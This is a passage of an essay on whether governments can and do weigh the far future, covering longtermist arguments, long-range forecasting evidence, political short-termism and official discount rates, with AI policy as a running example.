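With space settlement, the research beats the health programmes if *r* is below about 1 in 7,400 per year, which Tarsney finds plausible but far from obvious. Without space settlement, *r* would have to be below about 1 in 83 million, which he calls extremely demanding. But he chose most of his inputs to be unfavourable to the case for the far future. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and Earth in the far future supported 100 times as much value as it does today, the research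 would beat the health programmes whenever *r* was below about 0.6 percent, even without space settlement.

Uncertainty about *r* also strengthens the case. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The chance that an effect lasts 1,000 years is then the average of its chances under the two rates, which is 45 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the world is very stable. Averaging the rates themselves would wrongly give a chance of only 0.6 percent.

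Tarsney concludes that the case for giving priority to the far future passes his test if we simply maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views about the world, it passes only because of minuscule probabilities, perhaps on the order of one in a billion billion, of astronomically large benefits. He doubts that anyone should rely on expected value in such cases. He also suspects that we should think on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

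He also concludes that the effects of reforming institutions and values probably fade faster than those of preventing extinction, because later generations can reverse such reforms or achieve them anyway. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case for longtermism may nevertheless be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Both claims could be true, since a legislature can change far more than a donor with $1 million can, even if later legislatures can usually reverse those changes.

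### Good or bad?

The formula shows how long a difference is likely to last, but not whether it is an improvement. That depends on *p* and on the judgement that one state of the world is better than the other. Tarsney notes in a footnote that *p* can be negative, and that people consider such a project only if they judge *p* to be positive.

Suppose pandemic research might also make accidents and misuse more likely, so the evidence is compatible with any *p* from minus 1 to plus 2 in 100 trillion. With space settlement and a rate of 0.001 percent, the research could then be worth 33,000 times as much as the health programmes, or do about 17,000 times as much harm as the programmes do good. If the effect lasted longer, both figures would grow, but we still wouldn't know whether the research does more good than harm.

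Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It is often harmless in everyday life. A person who drives to work instead of taking the train slightly changes the traffic, which affects who meets whom and eventually who is born. Some of those people may do great good or great harm, but the driver has no reason to expect a better outcome from one choice than from the other, and so can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out.

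AI policy is harder because there are real reasons on both sides. A strict licensing law might give researchers time to make AI systems safer, but it might also let a less careful company or a more repressive state take the lead. These possibilities do not cancel out just because both are uncertain, and there is no established method for weighing them over a thousand years. Tarsney avoids part of the difficulty by assuming that a rational agent can give each possibility a precise probability. Someone who thinks the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities may find that neither passing the law nor rejecting it is the better choice.

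In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad argues that the option with the best long-term effects is the best option overall less often than many longtermists suppose. He identifies three factors that make this less common. The probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows, so that huge benefits add little to the expected value. Possible benefits and harms may offset each other where there is little evidence about either. And people may be unaware of the actions that would help the distant future most, in which case a government cannot choose them.

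His exception is the Spaceguard programme, which searched for large asteroids on course to hit the Earth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains why none of the three objections applies to it. Preventing extinction clearly improves the long-run future, astronomers can predict the paths of asteroids far ahead, and people knew they could carry out the search. AI policy has nothing comparable to orbital mechanics. A government can identify a catastrophe it wants to prevent, but it cannot calculate decades in advance which laboratory, if any, will cause one.

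### Forecasts over 25 years

Direct evidence about human foresight covers much shorter periods. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead that could be used to judge accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts can also be hard to check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that long-range forecasts were often too vague to score later. In other cases, the agency that collected the relevant data may have stopped.

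One small study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. Thirteen people had made theirs in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen participants in the two groups counted as specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group counted as specialists in territorial conflict.

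The study used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to an event that happened would score 0.01, while one who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. The table gives the average scores for the 25-year forecasts.

| Method | Nuclear powers | Borders and secessions |
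|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always predict the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The average rate was a demanding baseline because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from what later happened, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists and non-specialists both beat it on both topics. The specialists clearly beat the non-specialists on nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and 9 percent to those in which it did not. The specialists' expertise did not help on borders, where they gave only 37 percent to the changes that occurred, slightly less than the non-specialists did.

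Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to predict the specialists' nuclear forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions and aid could persuade it to stop. Political scientists have no equally reliable guide to when a country will break apart. Errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast over time as errors about nuclear weapons. When the researchers extended the trend, they found that soon after the 50-year mark, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50 percent. This extrapolation is rough at best because it rests on only three time periods.

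These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but they come from favourable conditions. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and admit to "loading the methodological dice". Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so a few cases strongly affect the scores. But participants judged about one country a minute, and might have done better with more time.

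The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war, which resembles the arrival of AGI more closely because neither had a precedent. Nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and the study treats the past rate of nuclear war as zero. On average, the nuclear specialists put the risk over the next 25 years at 11 percent, and everyone else put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had, despite their record on other questions. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group had forecast better in the past would not help anyone choose between the two estimates.

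Even if forecasters scored perfectly in such a study, a government would still lack much of what it needs to know. A forecast that North Korea will test a bomb does not show whether a particular treaty would prevent the test. To judge a decision, a government has to compare what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it does not, and it can observe only one of these outcomes.

### Disagreement about AI

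Forecasts about AI mostly concern the next few decades, and experts still disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the expert figures imply a chance of about 40 percent by 2050, since half of the 80 percent falls after that date.

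The panel's definition was demanding, since it required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The AI Futures Project, which produced the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on an earlier stage, when AI takes over programming and then research inside an AI company. That could happen years before AI passes the panel's test. MacAskill estimates a chance of more than one in three that a different event, an intelligence explosion, will begin within ten years. People who give different dates for these events may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

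Much of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Two ministers who consulted different panellists could therefore get very different advice. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the Forecasting Research Institute later judged, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. This is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, though systems that do well on tests may not do well in every occupation.

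Readers can also misunderstand the numbers. The panel's first report gave 23 percent for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post about the panel, objected that this was not a probability. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that events most closely matched the scenario. They could all expect 23 percent of panellists to choose it and still think it very unlikely to be the most popular choice. The institute corrected its wording.

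Some of the panel's questions come closer to what a government needs to know. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population, the chance of democratic decline in large economies, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. But these too are forecasts of events. They do not compare the world with and without such a restriction, or predict which differences would remain in a thousand years.

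### Choices that need less foresight

Defenders of long-range decisions can reply that a government can do some good for the year 3000 without predicting it. The strongest example is preventing extinction. Suppose we make no guess about whether human civilisation would be better or worse than any that might replace it. On MacAskill's estimates for Forethought, preventing extinction would still be good in expectation, but perhaps only a quarter as good as it first seems. This requires the judgement that civilisation is better than nothing, but hardly any knowledge of how it would develop.

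The reply also turns part of the problem into a short-range one. Whether a safety test would catch a dangerous AI system before its release is a question about the next few years, and people can check the answer. A government can have good evidence on such questions even if it knows nothing about the distant future. But it still needs that evidence, because everyone may agree that extinction would be terrible without knowing whether a particular licensing law makes it less likely.

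An AI takeover differs from extinction because, as MacAskill notes, AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. To say that preventing a takeover would be good for the distant future, and not just for the people a takeover would kill, we have to judge that this civilisation would be worse than ours. Most people will readily make that judgement, and it may well be right, but it depends on a claim about what a future civilisation would be like.

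Governments can also try to keep options open. They need to expect that later decision-makers will know more and use their knowledge well, even if they don't know which option is best now. That expectation is itself a forecast about future institutions and values. The options also have to stay open, and even a small yearly chance that somebody closes them for good adds up over a thousand years. A much shorter delay could still be worthwhile if it let researchers answer an important question. But keeping one option often means giving up another. A country that delays a powerful AI system keeps the option of never building it but may lose the option of building it first, so someone has to decide which matters more.

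A bolder reply is that governments may be able to influence which of a few stable outcomes occurs. If a rolling ball can come to rest in only two valleys, a push at the right moment could determine which. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant, which he thinks could matter even if the winner's system of government later changed greatly. On this view, a government would need to know which outcomes are stable, which is best and how to make that one more likely, but it would not need to predict the events of the intervening centuries.

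Tarsney accepts that some features of society may settle in this way, but warns that we may understand societies too poorly to identify those features while they can still change. The nuclear specialists of 1988 could learn from more than four decades of states building the bomb or deciding against it, but no society has yet been through the arrival of AGI.

The reply can also become circular. If AI will cause lock-in, its long-term effects should be easier to predict, because fewer things will change afterwards. But whether AI will cause lock-in is disputed, so that claim needs separate evidence before it can support the view that the future is predictable. Stability also does not help us rank the outcomes.

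## Why do governments favour the near term?

In 1977, a year before an election, Congress raised payroll taxes to secure public pensions until 2029. Voters would soon feel the tax, while many of the benefits would arrive after the members who passed it had left office. Congress still passed this law, and later the reform of 1983, so elections do not make governments incapable of looking ahead.

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs tries to explain both the usual neglect of the future and such exceptions. He describes three conditions a government must meet to make a policy investment. It must be safe enough from electoral punishment to impose costs now, able to predict with some confidence that the benefits will come, and institutionally capable of acting against organised groups that want others to bear the costs. Failing to meet any one of these conditions can prevent the investment,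 so a government may neglect the future even if it cares about it as much as the present.

The hurdles were unusually low in 1983. The pension fund was months away from missing payments, so doing nothing was dangerous too. Official actuaries already published projections for decades ahead. A bipartisan commission had helped the two parties agree on a plan, so neither could easily attack the other for the tax rises and cuts.

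### Elections and what voters notice

In the textbook electoral cycle, a government cuts taxes before an election so that the boom comes before polling day and the debt or inflation afterwards. The same incentive leads governments to postpone pain. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) cites the political scientist Paul Pierson's account of how Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan scheduled their deepest pension cuts to begin more than a decade after the laws passed. Concern about the next election may therefore lead governments to pass laws that take effect far in the future.

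This strategy works only if voters give less weight to what happens later. The best-known evidence that they do comes from American disaster policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending on relief, which helps people after a disaster, with spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. They matched both to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the country's 3,141 counties. They also compared each county with itself over time so permanent differences between counties would not distort the result.

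When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. These estimates are averages for the projects the government chose to fund, so the next dollar might achieve less. Much as these incentives would suggest, governments spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and sent more relief to counties that had supported the president's party at the last election.

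Voters in this study rewarded relief about as much when it came two or three years before an election as when it came in the final year, so they were not short-sighted in every sense. Payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Some of the apparent bias towards the present may therefore be a preference for personal payments over public goods. Healy and Malhotra could not separate the two because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

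Prevention is also harder to appreciate than relief, because voters can see a relief payment but have to imagine the flood that a levee prevented. Even a voter who cares about the future might reasonably judge the government by its response to floods if they cannot tell whether a levee will work. Legislators who passed a law that prevented an AI disaster would face the same problem, since they could point only to something that had not happened.

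Disasters can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of Californian voters approved a measure that included $4.1 billion for flood control. Many of these voters lived in places that would gain little directly from the spending. Late that year, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them exaggerates the decline, but Healy and Malhotra think even Katrina probably changed priorities only temporarily.

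Newer surveys find more public support for disaster prevention. In one, described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), respondents allocated 48 percent to preparedness, far more than the United States now spends on it. Majorities favoured prevention regardless of party, education or trust in government, even when it involved trade-offs. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators typically believe the opposite about the public.

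These surveys are consistent with the election results. Survey respondents are asked to consider prevention and weigh it against something else. On polling day, people choose between candidates and may not know that their county spent anything on flood protection. If the surveys are right, voters would accept prevention, but a politician who provides it still cannot count on them to notice.

### Impatience or doubt?

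Even people who pay full attention to a delayed benefit may discount it, either because they are impatient (time preference) or because they doubt that it will come at all. The distinction matters because a government may find it easier to earn people's trust than to make them patient.

In February 2008, Jacobs and Matthews tested whether people support a policy less when its benefits are further away. They recruited 1,067 American adults to represent the national population. Each read a short brief about a plan to raise taxes and cut pensions slightly now to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. The researchers randomly varied whether those larger changes would come in 5, 10 or 40 years, and kept the benefits in view while people answered so that nobody could overlook them. Support fell as the benefits moved further away, and was 10 points lower on a 100-point scale at 40 years than at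 5.

Two later experiments used conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The table compares the results.

| Experiment | Participants | Delays compared | Effect of the longest delay, compared with the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Matthews | 1,067 Americans | 5, 10 and 40 years | 10 points less support on a 100-point scale |
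| Finnish conjoint experiment | 830 Finns | 0–2, 5–10 and 20–30 years | 3.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen |
| Barnfield | 2,405 Britons | 10 to 100 years | 32 percentage points less likely to be chosen, among people aged 55 and over |

The effect sizes are not directly comparable because the study designs differed. The Finnish policies varied in seven ways, including subject, cost and likelihood of success, which left less room for timing to influence people's choices. A delay of five to ten years had no detectable effect on the Finns' support, even though it would extend beyond the next election. A large tax increase reduced support for a policy by about 19 percentage points, roughly five times the effect of a delay of 20 to 30 years.

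*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) describes a British experiment that tested whether people prefer early benefits because they expect to be alive to enjoy them. Participants chose between policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 lives. Support declined fairly steadily as the benefits moved further into the future, without the sharp drop beyond a person's likely lifetime that would be expected if self-interest explained the preference. Among people aged 20 to 34, moving the benefit from 50 to 65 years away reduced the chance of choosing a policy by 4 percentage points, and moving it from 65 to 100 years away reduced it by another 12. The second interval is more than twice as long, so the decline per year was similar. The pattern was much the same for parents and people without children, and for people on the left and right.

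The participants also much preferred saving 100,000 lives far in the future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. Barnfield suspects that the remaining preference for early benefits comes mostly from doubt that distant promises will come true, but he did not test this.

The evidence for doubt comes mainly from the American experiment. Jacobs and Matthews asked people whether the government wastes a lot of the money they pay in taxes, some of it or not very much. Among those who answered "a lot", willingness to pay for the pension plan was 18 points lower when its benefits were 40 years away instead of five. There was no detectable difference among the others, though all but 19 of them said that the government wastes some of the money.

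This result is less robust than its influence might suggest. It was clear only when the researchers asked about willingness to pay, and it was strongest among people who had not read an assurance that the plan would work. General trust in government made no difference, nor did beliefs about whether officials are crooked or serve special interests. The researchers also could not assign trust at random, so people who trusted the government may have differed from others in other ways. In the Finnish experiment, people with high political trust did not care significantly less about timing than others did, but there were only 87 of them.

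In experiments published in 2017, Jacobs and Matthews varied which institution would run a policy. People were more willing to support a long-term investment when they trusted the institution in charge, and when a rule prevented politicians from spending the money on something else. This suggests that people's support depends partly on whether they believe the promised benefits will arrive, though impatience may also play a part.

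Doubt that a programme will last could by itself produce a substantial bias towards the near term. Suppose people care equally about every year, but think that each new four-year government has a 5 percent chance of abandoning a programme. The programme would have a 60 percent chance of lasting 40 years, so they would give its benefits in year 40 only 60 percent of full weight. An observer might wrongly conclude that impatience leads them to discount the future by 1.3 percent a year.

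### What politicians believe about voters

Voters influence policy partly through what politicians expect of them. *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) studies this with three annual surveys of more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada. Each politician had to decide what to do about a major bridge in very poor condition. Quick repairs would keep it open for another ten years. A new bridge would last at least 60 years, but would take five years to build and disrupt traffic throughout.

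Most respondents chose the new bridge in each of the three years. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers described the traffic delays more vividly and made the repairs quicker in the survey's scenario, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. It fell by nearly as much among politicians who had answered both versions, so a change in who took part cannot explain the drop.

When the researchers asked the politicians to place their voters on a scale from short-term to long-term focus, 48 percent chose the short-term side, 35 percent the long-term side and the rest the middle. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. They also seemed more sensitive to how the delays were described.

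How soon a politician faced re-election made no detectable difference, which contradicts the usual account of electoral cycles. Local politicians in Canada usually win re-election, so they may have little to fear from an approaching vote. Electoral pressure may also begin only in the last few months, or affect taxes more than bridges. Or politicians may worry about voters throughout their terms, in which case their beliefs about voters would matter more than the election date. The effect of those beliefs is uncertain because the researchers did not change them experimentally, and a patient politician may simply assume that voters are patient too.

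Politicians may misjudge voters, and ordinary people misjudge each other too. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber's *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), a survey of 6,119 Americans, found that 80 to 90 percent underestimated public support for major climate policies. Psychologists call this kind of shared misperception pluralistic ignorance. It can discourage people from speaking up, and their silence then reinforces it.

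Other researchers have since found the same pattern in attitudes to future generations. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies with 6,464 participants, in which Americans of both parties widely supported institutions and policies to protect future generations but greatly underestimated their peers' support. Law and Syropoulos (2026) note that people rarely hear such concern in everyday conversation, the media or political debate.

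*Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026), the newest of these studies, measured how far ahead the concern extends. About 500 Americans said how many future generations, of 25 years each, elected officials should have in mind when making laws, and about 500 others estimated the national average. The first group's answer was about 16 generations, and the second group's estimate was 13.

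Pluralistic ignorance of this size cannot explain much short-termism on its own. Thirteen generations is more than 300 years, so a government that acted on the public's mistaken belief about itself would still look much further ahead than one that plans for the next few years or decades. The larger gap is between the concern people express, whether their own or what they attribute to others, and what governments do. The survey didn't ask anyone to give anything up, so it cannot show how much of that concern would remain if taxes rose.

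### Groups that pay and governments that change their minds

Suppose a new rule would cost ten companies $50 million each this year and save 100 million people $20 each in thirty years. The total saving would be $2 billion, four times the cost. But each company has good reason to spend a million dollars fighting the rule, while nobody has much reason to spend even an evening defending it. Sheffer and colleagues observe that the costs of a long-term policy are immediate and predictable, and fall on an identifiable group. The people who would benefit may not know it yet, and some may still be children.

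Organised groups sometimes support policy investment. Jacobs points out that an employers' association or a trade union often follows policy closely and expects to be around for decades. It may accept a cost now if it foresees a greater one that it cannot pass to someone else. A government's institutional capacity therefore depends partly on whether the groups it deals with can avoid the cost, for example by getting a sympathetic committee to shift it onto consumers or next year's budget.

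A government that overcomes all this opposition still cannot make its successors keep the policy. Investment can even tempt them to abandon it. If one government saves money for future pensions, the next can spend the growing fund on something more popular. Voters who foresee this have reason to oppose the saving, so this inability to make a promise believable, known as a commitment problem, also adds to the doubts that Jacobs and Matthews studied.

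A later government can defeat a policy's purpose without repealing it. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees, with completion due in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, by which time eight presidents had held office, counting the one in office during Betsy.

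New priorities can also quietly displace old ones. Healy and Malhotra found that US federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding firefighting, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to a shift of attention towards terrorism. Each government may have had defensible reasons for its choices, but a project that takes decades needs every successive government to continue it.

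### Do autocracies look further ahead?

If elections shorten a government's planning horizon, a ruler who does not face them might plan further ahead. The economist Mancur Olson made a well-known argument for this in 1993. A bandit who passes through a village once will take everything, but one who intends to rule it for decades will leave the villagers enough to plant next year's crops, and may build them a road, because he can tax the larger harvest.

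China seems to support the argument. It has invested more than 40 percent of its national income in most years since the mid-2000s, and built the world's largest high-speed rail network in under two decades. Its leaders could impose the burdens of such projects on people who might have blocked them in a democracy. But high investment is not always far-sighted, since some of the money went into housing that nobody needed. Many local leaders also stay in a post for only a few years, and have their own reasons to favour quick, visible results.

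Olson's argument also implies that a ruler who expects to lose power next year has the incentives of the passing bandit. Sandberg estimates that an end to ageing would prolong dictators' rule only a little, which suggests that many of them face such a danger. A dictator who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, so he has a stronger motive than an elected leader to spend whatever he must to stay in power now.

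In comparisons between countries, autocracies show no clear advantage over democracies. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's national income per person by about 20 percent after 25 years. Roman Krznaric, in *The Good Ancestor* (2020), ranks countries by indicators of how well they treat future generations, such as carbon footprints, child mortality and national saving. Most countries near the top are democracies, and most near the bottom are autocracies. Wealth may explain part of this pattern, since democracies tend to be richer. Economic growth over 25 years is also a poor measure of concern for people centuries from now.

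China's one-child policy shows why a long planning horizon is not enough. From 1980 until the end of 2015, the government limited many families to one child to prevent overpopulation decades later. Birth rates had already fallen steeply during the 1970s, and the country now has a shrinking population and a growing number of old people to support. An elected government would have found such a harsh policy hard to impose and even harder to keep for 35 years. The Chinese government did not have to win elections and was able to sustain the policy, but it still had to predict what the country would need decades later, and it had weakened the critics who might have told it sooner that it was wrong.

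Autocrats also face the commitment problem. If no court or parliament can hold an autocrat or his successor to a promise, investors and citizens who know this have little reason to rely on his plans. Some autocracies reduce the problem through a ruling party that outlasts its leaders, and some democracies reduce it through independent agencies and agreements between parties.

### People who cannot take part

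No form of government gives a vote to people who do not yet exist. Law and colleagues cite an estimate that around 19 billion babies will be born between now and 2200, more than twice the number of people alive today. None of them can lobby, strike, give evidence or punish a minister. Their absence would matter even if every living voter were patient and well informed, because a voter can be patient about her own pension and still care little about strangers in 2200. Some countries have created public bodies to speak for future generations, but these consist of living people who must guess what future people would want.

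This makes the successful pension reforms weaker evidence than they appear. Congress had secured the system until 2029, when a worker aged 25 in 1977 would be 77. Many of the people who paid for the reform could expect to benefit from it, and so could their children. The reform shows that an elected government can ask living people to wait half a century, but not that it can ask them to pay for benefits that begin after everyone they know has died.

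The experiments also stop far short of millennia. The longest delay among those described here was Barnfield's 100 years. Support was still falling at that point, but the trend can't be extended to a thousand years, because a straight line would soon give a negative probability of choosing a policy. People might become indifferent between one distant century and another, or might reject all promises about them as unbelievable.

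The 2026 survey by Law and colleagues used a scale that extended to 50 generations, or 1,250 years. On average, participants reported some moral concern for people up to 28 generations ahead. But the answers varied so widely that many must have been near one end of the scale or the other, and participants at the top might have chosen a higher number if the scale had allowed it. The survey therefore suggests that some Americans feel concern for people a thousand years away. It does not show what they would sacrifice for those people, or whether they would vote for a politician who asked them to.

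An AI measure is easier for a government to adopt if it also protects people who are alive now. A government that requires safety tests to prevent a catastrophe within ten years can appeal to its own voters, and would face roughly the same difficulties as one that builds levees. It could not make that appeal if it gave up a military or economic advantage solely to keep society from settling into a bad state for thousands of years, because living people would bear the losses and nearly all the benefits would go to people not yet born.

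## How much weight do governments give the distant future in their calculations?

When officials compare a cost now with a benefit later, they usually convert both into today's money. Economists call this discounting, and the discount rate determines how much a future cost or benefit is reduced for each year of delay. At 3 percent, $103 next year counts the same as $100 today. The reductions compound, so a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. Officials remove inflation first, so *r* doesn't account for rising prices.

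The choice of discount rate makes a modest difference to the present value of a benefit a few years away, but it almost entirely determines the present value of one a thousand years away. Suppose a policy would certainly produce a benefit worth $1 trillion in 1,000 years. The table shows that benefit's present value at several constant rates.

| Discount rate | Present value of $1 trillion in 1,000 years |
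|---|---|
| 3.5% | about a tenth of a cent |
| 3% | about 15 cents |
| 2% | about $2,500 |
| 1% | about $48 million |
| 0.1% | about $368 billion |

A government that applied a constant discount rate of 3.5 percent would not spend even one cent on this policy today. At 1 percent, it would spend up to $48 million, about 40 billion times the maximum at 3.5 percent.

### What goes into the rate

Many governments justify their rates with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who studied in 1928 how much a nation should save:

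*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

The first term, *δ*, is pure time preference, which reduces the weight of a benefit merely because it comes later. The second term allows for future people being richer. *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income.

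The British finance ministry's appraisal manual, the Green Book, adds a third term, *L*, for catastrophes and other risks that officials do not normally estimate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), which is part of the manual's guidance, sets *δ* at 0.5 percent, *L* at 1 percent, *η* at 1 and *g* at 2 percent, giving a discount rate of 3.5 percent.

These terms express different reasons for discounting. Someone who rejects pure time preference can still accept the growth term, which is a form of concern for the poor. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as we are. Taking a pound from us to give them a pound would be like taxing the poor to help the rich. The argument reverses if future people will be poorer, because *g* is then negative and benefits to them should count for more than benefits to us.

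The discount rate also depends on the type of benefit. An extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so HM Treasury leaves the growth term out of the rate for effects on health and life and discounts them at only 1.5 percent a year.

The growth term in the discount rate becomes implausible over millennia. If growth continued at 2 percent a year, people in 3026 would be about 400 million times as rich as people today. A government that discounts a benefit in that year at 3.5 percent is implicitly assuming growth of this kind.

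### The official rates

The United Kingdom has used lower discount rates for more distant years since 2003, and many other countries have followed. Each rate applies only to its own band of years, so officials discount a benefit in year 40 at one rate for the first thirty years and at a lower rate for the last ten. The rate in the 2003 schedule fell to 1 percent after 300 years. On that schedule, $1 trillion in 1,000 years had a present value of about $1.3 million. The standard schedule of February 2026 stopped at year 125.

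Some Green Book users had complained to HM Treasury that the discount rate unfairly disadvantaged large projects with distant benefits. The ministry commissioned an independent review from two economists, and their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended lower rates. The table compares their proposals with the February guidance. "Insurance projects" are measures that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic.

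| Years ahead | February 2026 guidance | Proposed, standard projects | Proposed, insurance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of $1 trillion in 125 years | $27 billion | $45 billion | $281 billion |

The reviewers thought the old figure for *g* was out of date and lowered it to 1.5 percent. They raised *η* to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point because the possibility of a rare economic disaster makes saving more worthwhile. The formula then gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.875 percent. They rounded this up to 2 percent after comparing it with government bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey, then added 1 percent for risk to reach the headline rate. The values they considered plausible for each term vary enough that other careful economists could have arrived at a different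 number.

The government adopted the 3 percent headline rate in its autumn 2026 Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that ministers wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing". These projects last for decades, and the change did not require anyone to think about millennia.

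American practice has been less stable. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, told agencies in 2003 to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw the new guidance and restore the old. Although nothing new had been learned about the people of 2125, this reduced the present value of a $1 trillion benefit a century away from $138 billion to $52 billion at 3 percent, or $1.2 billion at 7 percent.

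For years beyond 125, Freeman and Groom advise against using a schedule. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the rate changes a present value by about 13 percent over 125 years but by a factor of 2.6 over 1,000 years, and nobody can estimate the right rate that precisely. They recommend "explicit welfare analysis" instead, in which officials work out how a particular project would affect people's wellbeing at different times. This is sensible advice, but officials would then have to make the judgements about distant people that were built into the standard rate.

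### Why uncertainty favours a low rate

Governments that use lower discount rates for distant years rely partly on an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he argued that a government unsure which discount rate is right should average the present values that the possible rates produce, rather than the rates themselves.

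Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3.5 percent. A benefit of $1 trillion in 1,000 years is then worth either $48 million or almost nothing today, and the average is $24 million. A constant rate of 1.07 percent would give the same result. If the government averaged the two rates instead, it would use 2.25 percent and value the benefit at about $217.

The effect grows with time. In this example, the equivalent constant rate is about 2 percent for a benefit 30 years away and about 1.6 percent for one a century away. The high rate gradually stops affecting the average because the benefit's value at that rate approaches zero. Tarsney's averaging over possible rates of fading works the same way.

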